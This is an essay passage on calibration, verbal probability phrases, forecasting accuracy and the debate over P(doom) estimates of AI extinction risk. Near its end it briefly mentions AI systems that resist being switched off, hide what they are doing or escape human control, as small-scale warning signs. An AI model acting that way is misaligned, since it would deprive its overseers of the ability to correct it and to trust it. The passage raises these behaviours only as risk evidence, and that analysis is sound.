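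Ranking also gets harder once the easy cases are excluded. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* describes a study by Jeffrey Kline and colleagues of 840 emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness. The researchers had excluded anyone with an alarming heart tracing or other serious signs, and anyone the doctor thought needed admission. Only 23 of those who remained had a heart attack or a related condition. The doctors' impressions would have ranked a randomly chosen patient from these 23 above a randomly chosen patient from the rest about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

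An experienced person's confidence can stand in for a probability when the person has often made that kind of decision with good feedback, or when the decision requires only an ordering, such as whom to examine first. It can't when someone has to compare that confidence with a threshold the person has never worked with, or combine it with other evidence by Bayes' rule.

In those cases the confidence can still serve as evidence. In van Maanen's data, doctors judged a clot most likely in 74% of patients who had one and 39% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The ratio for a "no" was about 0.43. A hospital that knows how common clots are among its own patients could start from that rate and update it on the doctor's opinion. It should first check the ratio against its own records, because the value of a "yes" varied widely between studies.

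### Feeling sure

People tend to trust a judgement more when the person making it is certain. Kahneman learned to distrust such certainty as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt strongly that he knew how that person would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but the feeling persisted. He called it the *illusion of validity*.

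A simple puzzle gives the same feeling. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. What was the price of the ball? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, but about half the students at leading American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. A wrong answer can come to mind as quickly and easily as a right one, so a person can't tell from the feeling whether an answer came from skill.

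Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the problem to the fact that confidence tends to rise when pieces of information agree, even if the information is poor. Clues with a common source, like the news reports about Chernobyl, therefore inspire more confidence than they deserve. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the safe way to evaluate a judgement is to look at the environment and the person's history of learning it, and to ignore how sure the person feels.

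Real experts are often good at recognising when a case is unfamiliar. Weather forecasters and engineers commonly refuse to give opinions outside their own field. When a firefighter says "I've never seen smoke do that", the remark is evidence that the smoke is unusual. Such doubts deserve to be taken seriously, even from someone whose confident judgements are unreliable.

Tournament chess players overestimate their ability even though they have a public numerical rating that changes with their results. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin, Simons and Chabris (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The players claimed that their true ability was 89 points above their rating. If they were right, they would score about 63% of the points against opponents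 with the same rating.

Some of the overconfident players might have been improving players whose ratings lagged behind their ability, but only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached their claimed rating a year later. The weakest players overestimated themselves the most, and the top players were accurate. The study measured players' opinions of their own ability, not their judgement of positions on the board, where chess masters' intuition is excellent. It is a clear case of people being skilled at a task but poor at estimating their chances.

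An earlier survey supports this. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, asked poker and chess players to forecast how they would do. The poker players' forecasts were random guesses with an upward bias. The chess players also overestimated their results, but their guesses were informed by some idea of their place in the field.

Feedback may fail partly because people misremember it. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly for bonuses and learned their rank after each round. The managers stayed overconfident, which the researchers link to overly favourable memories of earlier results. The risk of misremembering is a good reason to keep a written record.

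### What training in calibration changes

Players and managers see their results, but nobody compares those results with the probabilities they had in mind beforehand. In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers that comparison. The volunteers answered 200 questions in each of eleven sessions, stated how likely each answer was to be right, and then saw how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several similar tasks but not to two others.

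This suggests that people can quickly learn what "80% sure" should feel like on one kind of question, but have to learn it again for another. Fractionated expertise follows the same pattern. A doctor who wants to give useful probabilities for lung clots probably has to practise on lung clots, writing down a probability before each scan.

This kind of practice corrects the use of numbers, but it is a slow way to learn how common a disease is, which was the practitioners' main difficulty in the survey. Looking that up is easier. Morgan and colleagues noticed that pre-test estimates were most accurate for the heart patient, and suggest that this is because doctors have calculators for that condition, although nobody could use one during the survey.

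Klein devised an exercise called a *premortem* for plans that happen only once. Team members imagine that their plan has failed disastrously, and each takes two minutes to write down why. They then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. The exercise is based on evidence that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, and it helps people with doubts speak up. It doesn't produce a probability, but it can reduce confidence that came only from everyone agreeing.

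## Stating the conclusion and checking it

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. They agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of working, but in their report they told the president only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable odds and approved the landing, which failed within three days. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that Gray later blamed his own vague wording and that Kennedy resented not being told of the doubts more clearly.

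### Standard phrases

American analysts had the same problem ten years earlier, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the text, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. After an official said he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant. They had all agreed on the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

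Kent proposed giving each probability phrase a fixed numerical range, and two large institutions now do this. A 2015 directive sets seven levels for US intelligence analysts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, also uses seven main phrases.

| US intelligence | Range | Climate panel | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
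| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The two scales define some ordinary words differently. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the intelligence analysts' scale and "about as likely as not" on the climate scientists' scale, so a reader who has learned one scale can misread the other.

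The climate panel rates its *confidence* separately, on five levels from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. This rating is close to what Keynes meant by the weight of evidence. The panel normally gives a likelihood only where its confidence is high.

American analysts also have confidence levels, but they sometimes use them where a probability should go. Friedman and colleagues discuss the official 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment explained the probability phrases, but its main judgements used none of them. On the claim that President Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable, or equally probable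 but based on thinner evidence.

### What readers make of the phrases

Fixed ranges help only if readers use them. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, published the percentages that 23 NATO officers had assigned to a list of probability phrases. The percentages for the same phrase varied widely, and many fell outside the ranges Kent had suggested.

In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers often differed from the official meanings of the panel's probability phrases, even when people could look those meanings up, and were related to the readers' own views on global warming. A later study by Budescu's team in 24 countries found that people generally placed the phrases closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely"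 something more probable.

Printing the range next to the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning in both studies. This adds only a few characters, so there is little reason to use the phrase alone. Readers also misinterpret the verbal scales that forensic scientists use.

Stating a probability as a number doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about artificial intelligence because she put the chance of it destroying humanity at only 15%. This bewildered experts, many of whom would call 15% alarming. But they knew from the number what she believed, and could see that they disagreed with her about what counts as a large risk.

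### What rounding costs

Intelligence agencies have defended expressing probabilities in words, arguing that numbers suggest too much precision. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council wrote that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". If forecasters can't tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance, vague phrases lose no information, and they might even help by toning down overconfident forecasts.

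Friedman and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded each volunteer's percentage to the middle of the range that a verbal scale would have put it in, and compared the Brier scores before and after rounding. Under the 2015 directive, for example, 58% and 79% both count as "likely" and become 67.5%. The researchers also used three equal ranges to imitate low, moderate and high confidence, and two to imitate statements such as "we judge that", which indicate only that something is more likely than not.

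The table gives the mean Brier score of the original forecasts and the average percentage by which rounding worsened the score on each question. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in a tournament year.

| Group | Original score | Official phrases | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
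| Trained people in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

Using the official phrases instead of numerical probabilities reduces most people's accuracy very little. If an event's real probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score goes up by (*p* − *q*)², so rounding an accurate 58% to 67.5% adds only 0.009. Doubling the width of the ranges makes the average increase about four times as large, so using two ranges instead of seven loses much more accuracy.

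The large percentages for superforecasters need some caution because they are averages of the change on each question, and a very good score can multiply many times without becoming bad. A superforecaster who says 2% about something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but still good. If the average score itself had risen by 562%, it would be about 0.62, far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The median change for superforecasters was smaller, at 1.7% with the official phrases and 142% with two levels.

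Most of the information lost in rounding was about events that were nearly certain to happen or not to happen. Friedman and colleagues also tried an older American scale with seven equal ranges, the lowest running from 0% to 14%. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts in that range worsened their scores by 86% on average, compared with under 2% for forecasts near the middle of the scale. Superforecasters could evidently tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance. Rounding in that range hurt other forecasters' scores less, and on the typical question it slightly improved their most extreme forecasts, presumably because some of them were too sure.

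On average, superforecasters could usefully divide the probability scale into about 11 ranges. Education and scores on a test of numerical skill didn't predict how finely a person could do this, but accuracy, practice, teamwork and an hour's training in probability did. Organisations can teach most of these, which weakens the common excuse that some analysts just aren't numbers people.

The study simulated verbal forecasts by rounding numerical ones, and it assumed that readers take "likely" to mean exactly 67.5%. Real readers don't, so in this respect the study probably understates how much accuracy is lost by forecasting in words. On the other hand, people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the organisers chose only questions with clear answers. The results may not carry over to forecasts ten years ahead. The participants were also volunteers, though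 Friedman and colleagues mention a separate study that found Canadian intelligence reports surprisingly well calibrated.

### Making the conclusion checkable

A number also lets people check later how good the judgement was. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of an expert who says the economy of Ruritania "may soon be facing a currency crisis". Nobody can show that this expert was wrong, because "may", "soon" and "crisis" have no fixed meaning. Philip Tetlock had noticed how rarely anyone holds forecasters to account, so he tied each forecast to something measurable and gave it a deadline.

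One outcome is weak evidence of how well someone judges probabilities. If a person gives 70% to an event that doesn't happen, they may have judged badly or been unlucky. Someone who makes 20 independent forecasts at 70%, all perfectly calibrated, has a more than 95% chance of seeing between 10 and 18 of them come true. Twenty results can therefore reveal only large errors, and it takes a few hundred to tell whether a person's 70% is really 60%.

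It is hard to make a question precise without changing its subject. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus had a question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and more than 1,300 forecasters collectively put the chance at 96%. The small print defined a match as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so anyone who read only the headline would have misunderstood what the forecasters were predicting.

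### Events that nobody can score

Some of the most important forecasts will never produce a track record, because if everyone dies, nobody will be left to compare the outcome with the forecast. The sources' usual example is human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). People call their estimates of its probability "P(doom)".

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk from AI. They don't object to such estimates as an academic exercise, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by forbidding companies to publish their AI models, owes those people a reason they could reasonably accept. A forecaster can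 justify a probability in three ways, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail here.

One is a reference class. Forecasters have looked at the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or whether people would lose control of it. They accept that every reference class involves some judgement, but think that forecasting human extinction from AI requires more of it than forecasting even the most unusual political events.

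Another is a theory that lets someone calculate the probability. For asteroids, astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of recorded small ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help to work out how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to destroy agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but even if that is right, we can't infer from it whether people would stay in control.

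The remaining reason is the forecaster's own judgement, but forecasters' estimates differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. If well-informed people who have heard each other's arguments still differ a hundredfold, an outsider has little reason to adopt any one of their numbers.

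### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when we choose between forecasters of rare risks, a good record on other questions proves very little. They support this with a calculation.

Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would it take for F to outscore G with 95% certainty?

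The two differ only on the 1% of events with a probability below 1%. On those events, G's expected Brier score is worse by the square of the difference between 1% and the true probability, which averages about 0.00003. Over all events, the average difference is only 0.0000003. Chance makes individual scores vary by far more than that, so it takes about a trillion forecasts to detect the difference. With the *logarithmic score*, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily, it takes about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that consistently overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

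That goes too far. Their calculation has F and G forecasting different sets of events, so each one's luck adds noise to the comparison. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and on their other assumptions about 80,000 forecasts would be enough with the Brier score. That is still a lot, but most of them are wasted on events where F and G agree.

A record of rare events alone would be much quicker to judge. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, either the forecaster overestimates rare risks or something with a 5% chance has occurred. An organiser could in principle collect 300 such questions with short deadlines. Narayanan and Kapoor's first problem, similarity, would remain. Someone who is good at judging the chances of a coup or a dam failure may not be good at judging the chance that AI kills everyone.

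They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and people who already worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. The choice of people to survey can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard in which the audience at an event about AI risk, before hearing the speakers, put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The questions differed slightly, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

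Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that scoring rules push forecasts upwards is less convincing. If a forecaster thinks the real chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the best number to report is the average, 0.37%, rather than the middle value, 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a possible distortion, but the average is also the right number for a decision. Similarly, in the collider case, the small chance that a safety argument is wrong can account for most of the total risk.

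### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can hold a credence about a unique event, but they deny that a government should act on that credence when the person can't explain it. The podcast Doom Debates therefore missed the point when it called their essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024).

A better reply is that people who refuse to give numbers still estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting on the essay fairly asked how they could know that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Their stronger position is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other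 people, but that is a political principle and doesn't depend on forecasts being unreliable.

People who state their credences as numbers can also work out what they would have to see before they agreed. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The sceptic thinks there is a 2% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid within five years, and would raise the estimate to 2% if it happened. The colleague thinks there is an 80% chance of such an attack, and would raise the estimate only to 11%. Since the possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one, the colleague's estimate should fall to 6% if no attack comes, while the sceptic's would hardly move. The two would still disagree about catastrophe, but they have found a question that will be answered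 within five years and have said in advance how they would respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend forecasting such questions. They think forecasts of what AI will be able to do, or how it will affect jobs, are useful because forecasters can build up a record on them. The remaining disagreement is over how much a record on those questions should count towards the larger question.

### The 2022 tournament after three years

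The 2022 tournament provides some evidence on this. It included short-term questions as well as the extinction forecasts, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 169 participants' forecasts.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the existing trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's.

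Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

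The institute also checked whether the people who did best on the short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on the short-term questions doesn't help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but only weakly. The questions covered bioweapons, energy and AI, and skill at predicting the cost of hydrogen may have nothing to do with judging AI. With only 38 questions, much of the difference between people's records is also due to chance, which would hide any real connection. The next large group of answers will come in 2030.

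Superforecasters were the most surprised by AI progress, but the four AI questions are weaker evidence than they appear to be that superforecasters also underestimated the danger. All four depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Faster progress may also bring forward both the danger and the defences against it.

### More recent estimates

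Newer surveys give some idea of how much the speed of AI progress matters. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, a broader event than extinction. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid enough that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

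Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities. A person who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance should put the risk at 2.8%. If they raise that chance to 50% after seeing the recent results, they should put the risk at 6%. Correcting a wrong forecast of progress therefore only about doubles the estimated risk, which doesn't explain hundredfold disagreements.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting ability in July 2026. The institute now publishes the median forecast of four leading models. The table lists these figures alongside earlier ones.

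| Date | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 5% |
| September 2026 | Four AI models | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12.3% |
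| November 2026 | 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |

The rows concern different events, so the table doesn't show a rise over time. The 2022 forecasts were for extinction, which can't be more probable than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which reports how models from 33 developers answered the 2023 researchers' question. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. But developers train these models on similar text, including people's published estimates, so the 241 answers may contain little more information than a few would.

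Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions have still made mistakes about AI. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI did solve one of these famous open questions in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts less so. Todd's own forecasts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Good forecasters usually do well by expecting little to change, as the simple rules in the 2022 tournament did, but this habit leads to errors in a field that is changing quickly.

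### Smaller harms and decisions

Harford doubts that exchanging P(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller disasters, which people can observe and which may tell us something about larger ones. The institute's 2026 panel also made such a forecast. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

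This is the asteroid method, and it works only if the same process produces both the small events and the large ones, as it does with impacts. A faulty AI system that causes a train crash may have little in common with one that escapes human control. If so, a long record of crashes would be little help in estimating the risk of extinction. Smaller cases in which an AI system resists being switched off, or hides what it is doing, would be a closer match.

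Knowing an accurate number may not be enough to decide what to do. Harford retells a story from the planning expert Kees van der Heijden about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners didn't ask what kinds of machines would supply that power, and these turned out to include laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone who knew that the risk from AI was exactly 3% would not know which policy would lower it.

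A government can sometimes make a decision without choosing between the estimates. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting if the risk of catastrophe this century is above 0.1%. Every figure in the table is above that, so officials could adopt the measure without deciding whom to believe, just as the family could book the £300 flat. If the measure is worth adopting only when the risk is above 4%, some figures are above the threshold and others below it, and we have no method for telling which to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor would object even in the first case, because they think all the estimates may be vastly too high. They prefer measures that are worth having even if the risk is negligible. But a government that accepted only such measures would reject every measure whose benefit depends on the danger being real, just as it would if it had put the probability close to zero.
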